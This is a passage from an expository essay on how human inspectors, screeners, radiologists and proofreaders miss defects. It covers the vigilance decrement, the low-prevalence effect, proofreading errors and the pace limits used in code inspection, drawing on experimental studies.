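Pacing experiments usually last an hour or less, but inspectors work much longer. Research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals, began with people who watched displays such as radar. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the laboratory study of vigilance to Norman Mackworth, who found in 1948 that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

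The vigilance decrement typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, and half of it within the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a paper on detecting the decrement from brain activity. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a fall of 15 per cent in half an hour of a monotonous task. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection. If the decrement occurs this early, that limit would come too late to prevent most of it.

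Researchers disagree about whether a checker's sensitivity or her criterion changes during the watch. A checker might start with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, and her hit rate might then fall to 68 per cent. Her false alarm rate should fall to about 0.8 per cent if only her criterion has risen, but rise to almost 5 per cent if only her sensitivity has fallen. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to measure sensitivity or criterion reliably.

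She may also have stopped looking for part of the time. If her attention is elsewhere for 15 per cent of the items, her hit and false-alarm rates both fall by that proportion, to 68 and 1.7 per cent. The usual formulas would then show a lower d′ and a higher c, although neither has changed while she is looking. Klein and Feltmate regard this as a distinct explanation, though one that is hard to tell apart from the others.

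The event rate, the number of items that appear per minute, might explain some of the disagreement. Higher event rates tend to produce a larger decrement. Some early researchers proposed that a change in criterion accounts for most of the fall at slow rates, while sensitivity falls more at fast ones. Yet Broadbent and Gregory (1965) showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds and found no fall in d′. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, people judged a row of disks every two seconds, and d′ held steady while hits and false alarms both tended to fall. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also cites the view that much of the decrement is a change in response bias, driven by motivation and effort. There is therefore stronger evidence that the decrement is larger at high event rates than that a loss of sensitivity causes it.

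### Less time per item or more items per hour

When a factory speeds up a line, each item usually gets less time and more items pass per hour. Less time per item can reduce detection from the first item of the shift by cutting the search short, and the higher event rate can make detection decline more steeply as the shift goes on.

An experiment could separate the effects of search time and event rate by showing every item for five seconds and changing only the gap between items. Twelve items would pass per minute with no gap, and six with a five-second gap. Search time would be the same in both conditions, so any difference in detection would come from the event rate or from the rest that the gaps provide.

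Conveyors also allow event rate and viewing time to be varied separately. The number of items per minute is the belt speed divided by the spacing between items, while the time each item stays in view is the length of the viewing area divided by the belt speed. Doubling both speed and spacing leaves the event rate unchanged but halves the viewing time. The higher speed also makes the items harder to see, since the inspector has to follow them with her eyes. For this reason, *Eye Movement Behavior as a Predictor of Performance on Paced Visual Inspection* measured how well people could resolve moving targets. In the orange-sorting experiment, by contrast, denser loading both increased the number of oranges per minute and reduced the time inspectors had for each one.

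In ordinary work, the timing of an inspector's misses is a clue to their cause. If she misses many seeded errors in the first ten minutes, a break won't give her the extra search time she needs. If she starts well and then declines, rest or a change of task is more likely to help.

Reaction times tend to lengthen during a watch, and a self-paced inspector can compensate by taking longer over each item. Suppose tiredness raises τ from 6.6 to 8 seconds. With a fixed five-second window, detection would fall from 53 to 46 per cent. A self-paced inspector could stay at 53 per cent by spending just over six seconds on each item, though she would check fewer items. Whether this happens on a real line is uncertain, because many vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a defect on a product usually stays in view long enough for a second look.

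### Self-paced work under a quota

Many inspectors work without a conveyor but must still meet a quota. A quota of 2,880 items in an eight-hour shift allows ten seconds per item, including any breaks. Garrett, Melloy and Gramopadhye (2001) distinguish per-lot from per-item pacing in *The effects of per-lot and per-item pacing on inspection performance*. A quota is a per-lot limit, so the inspector can spend 3.8 seconds on an easy item and 16.2 on a hard one and still average ten.

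She can also fall behind. Suppose all the items have a τ of 6.6 seconds and she spends 15 seconds on each item in the first half. She then has five seconds for each of the rest, and her detection rate drops from 90 to 53 per cent. Over the shift she finds 71 per cent of the defects, compared with 78 per cent at a steady ten seconds.

A queue can limit inspection time more strictly than a quota, because people are waiting for each item. Airport screeners press the button themselves, but *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* gives average inspection times of only 3 to 5 seconds per image when passenger flow is high. Pharmacists with production targets face similar time pressure. Such jobs are self-paced in the sense that the checker presses the button, but the term is a poor guide to how much time the checker can take.

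Even without a quota or a queue, inspectors may not choose their pace well, because people tend to stop searching sooner when errors are rare.

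## Why rare defects are missed more often

Checkers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Researchers noticed this pattern, called the low-prevalence effect, in factories before they studied it in the laboratory. According to Embrey, inspection researchers had often seen the chance of detecting a fault fall with the fault rate, as in Fox and Haslegrave's 1969 study.

Early studies disagreed about whether inspectors adjust their criterion to the fault rate. In an experiment by Wallack and Adams that Embrey reviews, seven inspectors did not seem to adjust theirs, though they had not been trained with some of the rates. Drury and Addison (1973) studied a glassworks where special examiners rechecked a sample of the colour television tubes that inspectors had passed or rejected. The inspectors matched their criterion to the incoming quality only after the factory moved the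 examiners close to the inspection point, so that inspectors heard about their mistakes much sooner.

Embrey's own experiments also suggest that people need some way of learning that defects have become rare before they respond to the change. People adjusted their criterion to a change in the defect rate between sessions if they received feedback, and to a change within a session if somebody warned them.

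### Rare targets in the laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, drew psychologists' attention to the problem. They asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent and were much quicker to answer that there was no tool. The escape rate still fell, from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent, because there were far fewer tools to miss.

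*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that research on vigilance had already suggested that people would miss rare signals, but that this research used brief signals rather than images that stay in view.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes Wolfe and Van Wert's 2010 dual-threshold model as the leading explanation. The two thresholds are how much evidence a person wants before calling something a target and how long they will search before giving up.

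### A higher criterion

The evidence threshold is the criterion, c. A checker with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 misses 16 per cent of the defective items and wrongly rejects 16 per cent of the good ones. If she raises c to 0.8, she misses 42 per cent and wrongly rejects only 4 per cent, although her ability to tell good items from bad has not changed. Whether the change makes sense depends on how common defects are. The table shows her errors in a batch of 1,000 items. Some totals differ by one from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

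| Defective items | Criterion | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 79 | 79 | 159 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 210 | 18 | 228 |
| 20 | 0 | 3 | 155 | 159 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 8 | 35 | 44 |

When half of the items are defective, the higher criterion increases the total number of errors. When only 20 of 1,000 are defective, it adds five misses but prevents 120 false alarms. A checker who wants to make as few errors as possible should therefore become more reluctant to report defects when they are rare. With 20 defects, the higher criterion is worse only if a miss does more than about 23 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss probably does that much harm when the defect is a bomb or a tumour, but probably not when it is a scratch on a cheap part.

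### A shorter search

The quitting threshold is the point at which a person stops searching an item and passes it. This threshold can fall when defects are rare, which makes checkers who set their own pace faster.

Drury and Addison suggested that the glass inspectors adjusted their criterion to keep the share of faulty tubes among those they passed roughly constant, because managers judged them partly on that figure. The same aim could lead a checker to search each item for less time when defects are rare. Suppose she tolerates an escape rate of 1 per cent, with a τ of 6.6 seconds and a detection ceiling of 1. If 20 per cent of the items are defective, she can miss only 5 per cent of the defects, so she has to search for about 20 seconds before giving up. If 2 per cent are defective, she can miss half of them, and 4.6 seconds is enough. Her output rises from about 210 items an hour to about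 790, while customers receive as many defective items per thousand as before, so her manager may well conclude that she has become more efficient.

Few people probably calculate like this, but experience could have a similar effect. In *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) note that errors on earlier searches can influence when people stop searching. A checker who sees few defects has few chances to make the kind of error that would slow her down.

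Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, asked 141 students to look for a T among offset Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of the displays. Students who took longer to answer "absent" were much more accurate, measured as hits minus false alarms (a correlation of 0.79). The aircraft inspectors' times, by contrast, did not predict their performance. Perhaps the students differed less in skill and more in how soon they gave up. Some may also have put little effort into a dull task done for course credit.

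Faster answers do not fully explain the higher criterion. If they did, very common targets should lead people to give fast "present" answers, with many false alarms. When Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98 per cent of simulated bags, false alarms rose but "present" answers did not get faster, according to the abstract Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

Fixing the time per item would therefore solve only part of the problem. A conveyor can stop an inspector from moving on early, but it can't make her keep looking, and it doesn't lower her criterion for reporting a defect.

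### The size of the effect

In July 2026 Caruso and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 29 publications, with 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1 to 30 per cent) and medium prevalence (40 to 60 per cent). They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which expresses it relative to the spread of the scores.

The criterion shift was large (g = −1.80, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The negative sign means that people had a higher criterion at low prevalence. Because g is a standardised difference, this is not a change of 1.8 in c, and it can't be converted directly into a miss rate. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

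These results do not rule out a large role for early quitting. A person who looks at less of each image will miss more targets but also come across fewer harmless objects that could cause a false alarm. As with lapses of attention during a long watch, the usual formula can then give a higher c even though the person judges each object exactly as before.

The average probably overstates the shift. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results and reject weak ones, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely reason. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. They expect future results to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, so some tasks may show almost no shift.

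Caruso and colleagues expected short time limits to increase the shift, but they found no reliable difference between experiments with no limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because experiments with strict limits often differ in other ways, such as having simpler displays. The analysis also tests only whether a time limit changes the effect of prevalence, so it would not detect hurrying that raised the miss rate by the same amount for rare and common targets.

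Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of the images. Targets are far rarer in many real checks. For example, about three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. The criterion shift grew with the gap in prevalence, so the effect may well be stronger in those checks, but the meta-analysis contains too little evidence below 1 per cent to estimate by how much.

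In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from an airport-screening game. Players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they were less familiar with them, and not only because they didn't expect them.

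Results from the game also suggest that people respond to how often each kind of target appears, not just how often they find any target. A checker who regularly finds common errors can therefore still be poor at finding a rare kind. In mammography, for example, a sign of cancer called architectural distortion appears in fewer than 0.05 per cent of cases.

### Feedback and ordinary work

In many of these experiments, people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which could teach people to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image increased the criterion shift by about 0.97. Summaries after each block of images had no reliable effect, but all six estimates for them came from a single publication.

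Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested the effect of feedback. People searched for a T among Ls in blocks where 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the displays contained one. The 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of targets and stopped searching sooner when targets were rarer. Among the 98 people without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or search time, but false alarms increased when targets were rarer.

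The increase in false alarms resembles prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rare. Without feedback, people who keep answering "absent" may suspect that they are missing something, and so become more willing to report a target.

Most inspectors, proofreaders and radiologists get little immediate feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect in ordinary work. But this does not justify expecting the effect to disappear. The overall average shift of 1.80 covers experiments with and without feedback, so if feedback adds 0.97, the experiments without it probably still average at least 0.8. Cox also used a low prevalence of 20 per cent, which is not very rare. Even without immediate feedback, workers can learn from training, colleagues or years of experience that errors are uncommon.

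Feedback can also help. In the glassworks, faster feedback let the inspectors adjust their criterion and also raised their d′. Embrey was unsure why d′ rose, but thought the examiners might have taught the inspectors something about what the critical faults looked like.

### Professional searchers

In one hospital study, radiologists missed far more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that the overall prevalence of cancer barely changed. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the test session.

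Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because a test session and a clinic also differ in interruptions, time pressure and whether readers know they are being tested. Earlier laboratory studies of radiologists had mixed results. But the hospital study used experts and the same images in both settings, so it is strong evidence that the problem isn't limited to students looking for letters.

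*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that newly trained screeners also miss rare targets. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, professionals and novices did not differ reliably in how far prevalence shifted their criterion. Expertise may still improve detection at every prevalence, but it does not seem to prevent the shift.

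### Attempts to reduce the effect

Forcing people to respond more slowly may not help them find rare targets. Wolfe's team tested this in one of seven experiments published in 2007, and Peltier and Becker's summary reports no improvement in detection. A delay doesn't make people search, and a person with a high criterion may dismiss a target however long she looks at it. However, Caruso and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the criterion shift.

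Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have also failed. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, showed people half of the objects first and added the rest a second later, but this did not help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe experiments in which an eye tracker was used to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People searched no more thoroughly and missed just as many rare targets.

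Fleck and Mitroff instead proposed that people see the target but press "absent" out of habit. When they let people correct their last answer, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Other researchers, including a team that used realistic X-ray images of luggage, could not reproduce this result.

In the 2007 experiments, the only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long runs of rare targets without feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also made more false alarms. Hits and false alarms also both rose when Schwark and colleagues gave people false feedback, telling them after 20 per cent of the images they had correctly passed that they had missed a target.

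The rarer defects are, the more false alarms a checker raises for each extra defect she catches. If the checker with a d′ of 2 lowers her criterion from 0.8 back to 0, she raises about 23 extra false alarms per extra defect caught when 2 per cent of the items are defective, and about 117 when 0.4 per cent are. An employer might accept this if a false alarm means taking a second glance, but not if it means unpacking a suitcase.

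Rewards can help somewhat. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same reward. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger influence.

An employer could also select people who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker explained more than half of the variation in their students' accuracy on rare targets with five measures, including visual working memory, vigilance and introversion. Another of the five, accuracy on the same search task with common targets, had a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy on rare targets, which is about 45 per cent of the variation by itself. A short trial of the actual job may therefore be more useful than a personality test.

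### Probe trials and threat image projection

Becker and colleagues tried spreading displays with known targets, called probe trials, through the work instead of presenting them in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among offset Ls in 250 ordinary displays, without feedback. Ten per cent of these displays contained a T. In one version, 50 probes, each with a T, appeared at random among the ordinary displays. After each probe, a red circle showed where the T was. The probes improved detection of the Ts in the ordinary displays about as much as a burst of 50 extra displays did.

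The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the probes contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

A third experiment recorded the eye movements of 32 students. One letter appeared in 80 per cent of the probes and the other in 20 per cent. Detection rose from 68 to 76 per cent. The share of targets that students missed without looking at them fell from 18 to 13 per cent, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change significantly. Students looked at about the same number of letters before giving up. Becker and colleagues conclude that the probes mainly changed where people looked first. When T was the common probe, students looked sooner at objects with straight lines.

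This suggests that rarity can affect the order of a search as well as its length. Donnelly and colleagues describe a related problem with colour. People use a target's colour to decide where to look when most objects of that colour are targets, but much less when many are harmless. In baggage, many harmless objects have the same colours as weapons or explosives, so screeners may stop using colour to guide their search, even though it is useful, because it so seldom leads to a threat.

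In the fourth experiment, probes helped both with and without feedback, which suggests that they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because otherwise people miss about 30 per cent of the probes and learn nothing from them.

Probes did not increase false alarms in any of the four experiments. That is encouraging, but an L is easy to tell from a T, and false alarm rates were below about 2 per cent throughout. A task with more ambiguous objects could easily give a different result.

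The experiments also used many probes. In the first, the probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. Reaching 25 per cent in a job where 4 items in 1,000 are defective would take about 330 probes for every 1,000 real items. Fewer might be enough, but these experiments did not test targets this rare.

Probes take time that checkers could spend on real items. In the last three experiments, students saw 50 probes for every 150 ordinary displays, which raised the number of displays by a third. On the random-search curve with no ceiling, a checker who finds 68 per cent of defects would find 78 per cent if she searched each real item for a third longer. That is slightly more than the probes achieved in the eye-tracking experiment. But she would have to spend the extra time searching, and people forced to slow down may not do that.

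Airports in many countries already use a similar system called threat image projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately when she has detected it. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. However, airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways, and outsiders cannot check its current results because the performance data are classified.

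Inserting known cases has been less promising in medicine. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

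## Proofreading speed and the errors readers miss

An inspector looking for cracks knows roughly what a crack looks like and can pass quickly over smooth metal, but a proofreader has no such shape to look for, because many errors in a text are real words that are wrong only in context. A proofreader also reads the lines in order, so one pass covers nearly the whole page. Most missed errors are therefore probably ones the proofreader looked at but did not recognise. On the speed-accuracy curve, these misses depend more on the ceiling a than on the search time constant τ.

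### How readers correct a text without noticing

The psychologist Kenneth Goodman argued in 1967 that skilled readers take in only a few cues from the page and guess the rest, which would explain why people overlook misprints. In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, Huang and Staub (2021) say they think this account is mostly wrong. Eye-tracking experiments show that skilled readers look directly at most words. They are more likely to skip a predictable word, but only when they can see it at the edge of their vision. If a different word is in its place, they usually look at that word.

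Prediction seems to matter in how readers interpret the words they see. On the account that Huang and Staub favour, a reader treats the text as an imperfect copy of what the writer meant. The reader weighs how likely each possible message is, and how easily it could have turned into the words on the page:

P(meant | seen) ∝ P(meant) × P(seen | meant)

A reader who seems to see "the the" may be looking at a real error, or may have taken in a single "the" twice. If writers double one "the" in 10,000, and readers take in a single "the" twice once in 1,000 times, a misreading is about ten times as likely as a real error. The reader is therefore usually right to ignore the impression, but will miss the error when it is real. Readers probably take in a longer word such as "swing" twice far less often, so "swing swing" is more likely to be a real error.

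Experiments by Gibson and colleagues support this account. People tend to read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if it contained the missing "to". They are much less likely to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", perhaps because a short word is easier to drop by mistake than to add. They also correct fewer sentences when many of the experiment's other sentences are implausible. Readers may therefore be more likely to mentally correct errors in a text that has few of them, much as screeners are more likely to pass a bag when targets are rare. But Huang and Staub warn that the comprehension questions in some of these experiments may have encouraged people to guess what the writer meant.

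Readers slow down or look back when they notice an error, but when they miss one, their eyes move as if the sentence were correct. If they perceive the missed error and then correct it, they must do so before their eyes can react. Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes hold two words in mind before fitting either into the sentence, so they can read "on sat" as "sat on" without delay.

### Which errors readers miss

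In experiments at Staub's laboratory, people read single sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. After each sentence of interest, they were asked whether anything was wrong with it. They answered ordinary comprehension questions after the others, so that they would read normally instead of hunting for errors. In a follow-up, 17 children aged seven and eight were given some of the same sentences.

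| Error | Example | Adults who noticed | Children who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 46% | 18% |
| Missing "the" | jumped off swing | 67% | 31% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | The boy on sat the school bus | about 86% | – |
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | about 90% | 70% |

The adults almost never objected to a correct sentence, but the children objected to 17 per cent of them. The children also objected to only 18 per cent of the sentences with a repeated "the", which is no better than guessing. Yet they read very slowly and often looked directly at both words. Reading slowly is not enough to catch an error if the reader assumes they misread the text, as Huang and Staub suggest beginners may do.

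Adults who looked directly at both copies of a repeated "the" noticed the repetition only 66 per cent of the time. Making people look at every word in a single reading might therefore raise detection from 46 per cent to about 66, but probably not much further. Even this may be too optimistic, because people who happened to look at both words may have been reading more carefully.

In a study by Healy and Zangara, people reading sentences aloud failed to read out both copies of a repeated "the" more than 30 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for a repeated "one". The two words are equally short, so length doesn't fully explain why readers miss a repeated "the".

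In proofreading experiments, people detect misspellings that produce non-words more often than wrong but real words. They also detect errors in content words, such as nouns and verbs, more often than errors in function words, such as "of" and "the". In one comparison of 24 young and 24 older adults, the older group detected spelling errors as well as the younger group but missed more errors of grammar and meaning, especially in difficult passages.

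Readers are more likely to overlook a misspelling in a word they expect. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, gave students a 14-page biography of Al Gore containing 40 misspellings, 10 repeated words and 10 missing ones. Each misspelling changed one vowel without changing the sound, as in "sistem". Some students saw it after "solar", which makes "system" easy to predict, and others after "cosmos", which does not. Students detected errors more reliably in the unpredictable words, whether they were reading for errors, for comprehension or for both.

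Instructions did, however, change the effect of syllable stress. When students read for comprehension, they were better at detecting misspellings in stressed syllables than in unstressed ones, which suggests that they were partly listening to the words in their heads. This difference disappeared when they read only for errors. Proofreaders can therefore suppress some habits of normal reading, but Harris and Perfetti's results suggest that they cannot suppress prediction.

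Detection also depends on how much text a reader needs to notice the error. A reader can spot "sistem" from the word alone, but needs three words to see the error in "The keys is" and may need several thousand to see that a date contradicts an earlier page. Asano and Yokosawa (2007) compared several characteristics of errors in *Factors affecting the efficiency of proofreading* and found that the span of text needed had an especially large influence on detection. Professional proofreaders also handled spans of text differently from novices.

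### Familiar text

Two eye-tracking experiments found little evidence for writers' common complaint that they can't see their own mistakes. In the first, people were no worse at proofreading their own writing than other people's. In the second, people studied their text until they knew it extremely well, and their disadvantage in proofreading it was weak and not statistically significant.

In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy and Begin (1984) found that people detected spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. They proposed that a familiar passage takes less effort to process, which leaves more attention for the spelling. Pilotti and Chodorow (2012), however, found that detection fell as familiarity rose. They suspected that the results differed because Levy's readers proofread whole essays, while theirs proofread sentences taken out of essays.

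How people became familiar with a text may also affect how many errors they notice. In other experiments by Pilotti's team, people noticed more misspellings in a passage after typing it, but not after writing an essay based on its information. Typing draws attention to letters, whereas writing an essay draws attention to meaning. It is therefore not necessarily a mistake to give a proofreader a text she has already read, but the text's author may benefit less from being familiar with it.

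### Errors per page

Ahr (1959), in *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, tested whether proofreaders miss more errors when errors are rare. He divided 216 students into six groups of 36 and gave them a chapter on the geography of Canada, with a different number of errors for each group. He used a table of random numbers to choose where each error went and which letter it affected. The students could read the text only once.

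| Errors per five pages | Found, pages 1–5 | Found, pages 6–10 | False alarms per person, pages 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 69% | 73% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 66% | 80% | 3.7 |
| 15 | 87% | 70% | 3.4 |
| 30 | 84% | 88% | 6.4 |
| 60 | 86% | 85% | 4.8 |
| 120 | 81% | 77% | 5.2 |

Over the ten pages, the detection rate rose from 71 per cent at the lowest density to 86 per cent at 30 errors per five pages, then fell to 79 per cent at the highest. Ahr thought that people who come across few errors stop expecting them. He suggested that at very high densities people may miss an error because they are still reacting to the previous one, or because marking so many errors makes the task longer and more tiring.

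The experiment is weaker evidence than the number of students suggests, because everyone in a group read the same errors. With only six errors in five pages, one hard error can lower the group's score by up to 17 percentage points. The score of the group with 15 errors fell from 87 to 70 per cent between the first five pages and the next five, a drop as large as the effect Ahr was looking for, although the density of errors had not changed.

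For the last five pages, he split every group into thirds and gave them texts with 6, 30 or 120 errors. Readers found an average of 75, 74 and 80 per cent of the errors, and the differences were not significant. The error density on the earlier pages made no significant difference either. Rarity may still matter in proofreading, but this experiment does not give a reliable estimate of how much.

A simple change of criterion also doesn't explain the false alarms well. If rare errors had made students more reluctant to report, false alarms should have fallen along with detections, but they varied with no clear pattern. False alarms did make up a much larger share of the marks when errors were rare. The average student wrongly marked 5 words at both the lowest and highest error densities, but correctly marked about 8.5 of the 12 errors at the lowest density and about 190 errors at the highest.

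Some kinds of error were also harder to find than others. Students found 88 per cent of the words with one wrong letter, 80 per cent of those with two letters swapped and 74 per cent of those with a letter missing.

### Reading time and accuracy

Ahr did not record how long anyone took. In the two eye-tracking experiments on people's own writing, students who spent more time and made more fixations detected more errors. As with the aircraft inspectors, these results do not give a speed-accuracy curve, because they compare different people working at paces they chose themselves, and because marking more errors takes longer.

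The link between reading speed and noticing errors was weak in Staub's laboratory, where people were not proofreading. Slower readers noticed somewhat more swapped words (a correlation of 0.34) and perhaps more repetitions of "the" (0.26, just short of significance), but no more omissions. Reading time accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in how many swapped words people noticed. Huang and Staub also compared each person's readings and found that people did not read unusually fast when they missed an error. This is evidence against skimming at those moments, but it doesn't show what would happen if readers had to hurry.

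Levy and Begin describe earlier work in which Levy limited the time, and people again found more errors in familiar passages. But that work compared only familiar and unfamiliar text, so it shows that familiarity can move the speed-accuracy curve, not what shape the curve has.

Kanwisher's 1987 experiments on "repetition blindness" varied the pace of reading. People saw a sentence one word at a time, at a fixed rate, and then reported it. At 117 milliseconds per word, they left out the second "ink" in sentences like "When she spilled the ink there was ink all over" almost 80 per cent of the time. At 250 milliseconds per word, which is close to the average reading speed, the effect disappeared. These results are a poor guide to proofreading because the second "ink" was not an error, the readers could not look back, and Huang and Staub think that a different mechanism makes people overlook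 "the the" in normal reading.

Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, reviewed 26 experiments that compared proofreading on screen with proofreading on paper. Nearly all of them measured both speed and accuracy. Some gave people 10 to 50 minutes per text, some only 2 to 4, and a few set no limit. Error density ranged from about one error per 170 words to one per 15. Because the experiments differed in so many ways, comparing the short ones with the long ones would reveal little about the effect of time.

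The results on accuracy were mixed in every decade. In most experiments, people were either less accurate on screen than on paper or not reliably different. Before 2000, they usually read more slowly on screen. In four experiments by Gould and his colleagues at IBM, readers were significantly slower on screen but not significantly less accurate. One plausible reason is that they slowed down until they could read the blurry characters properly. If so, they could have missed more errors if they had been required to read a fixed number of words per hour. None of the experiments after 2000 found that screens slowed people down, probably because displays had become sharper.

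The review also gives a reason not to trust proofreaders' sense of how well they are doing. In an experiment by Hargis and colleagues, people expected to be equally accurate on screen and on paper, but missed more errors on screen. In three experiments by Köpper and colleagues, people reported more eyestrain on screen but did no worse than on paper. Vitello warns that most of the participants were university students, so professionals might perform differently.

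### What a words-per-hour limit could rest on

A speed limit is easiest to justify for misspellings, because finding them takes little more than a proper look at each word. Ordinary reading, at 250 milliseconds per word, covers 14,400 words an hour, and a much higher quota would force the proofreader to skip words. But the 14,400 figure leaves no time for marking errors. If a 300-word page has four errors and each takes five seconds to mark, the page takes 95 seconds instead of 75, and the rate falls to about 11,400 words an hour. Even that is an upper bound, since proofreaders may need to read more slowly than people who read for pleasure.

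Reading more slowly the first time may do little to catch repeated or missing function words, since people overlook these errors even when they look straight at them. A second reading could help more. If each reading independently had a 46 per cent chance of catching a repeated "the", two readings would have a 71 per cent chance. The real figure is probably lower, because a reader who has mentally corrected an error without noticing it is likely to do so again. Software can find repeated words without this problem.

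A proofreader has to understand the sentence to notice a real word used in the wrong place, so the speed limit should depend on how difficult the text is. A page of contract law needs more time than a page of a children's story with the same number of words. To find out how much more, an employer could insert wrong words into both kinds of text and have the same proofreaders read comparable pages at several set speeds.

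Words per hour is the wrong unit for measuring how fast someone checks for errors that can be found only by comparing distant parts of a document, as it can be for program code. If a report has 30 figures that should match a table in the appendix, and each comparison takes 20 seconds, checking them takes ten minutes whether the report has 5,000 words or 20,000.

As with the oranges, any single limit also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a proofreader working at a fixed speed finds 90 per cent of misspellings and 60 per cent of wrong words. In a text with 80 misspellings and 20 wrong words, she finds 84 per cent of the errors. If a spelling checker removes all the misspellings first, her detection rate drops to 60 per cent, although she reads at the same speed and just as well as before.

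## Code inspection rates and defects found

In a formal software inspection, which resembles proofreading, several colleagues read a program or design document to find defects before the project continues. Fagan described the method at IBM in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. Fagan had started out in hardware engineering and manufacturing, where an error in a finished chip meant scrapping the parts, so companies tried hard to find defects before production.

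A trained moderator first decides whether the document is ready and chooses the inspectors. Each inspector studies it alone and notes possible defects. At a meeting of no more than two hours, a reader presents the document a portion at a time, the inspectors discuss what they noticed, and a recorder lists the defects. The author corrects them, and the moderator checks the corrections. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* advises managers to stay away, so that nobody fears being judged by the number of defects in their work.

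### Where the pace limits came from

Organisations that use formal inspections usually limit the pace. A limit of 200 lines of code an hour, for example, gives a reviewer an average of 18 seconds per line.

These limits came mostly from companies' own records. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, related effort per thousand lines to effectiveness, using data from several hundred code inspections and later testing. Bell Labs then used the model to recommend preparation times and inspection rates. IBM had already told each site, in *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), to adapt its time estimates to its own conditions.

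NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory based its 1988 inspection guidelines on other organisations' experience, and advised moderators to cover at most 40 pages in a two-hour meeting. NASA tells moderators to use their own organisation's figures if they have any, and otherwise the general recommendations in NASA's inspection standard. A team may therefore be following a limit based on documents quite different from its own.

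### NASA's inspection records

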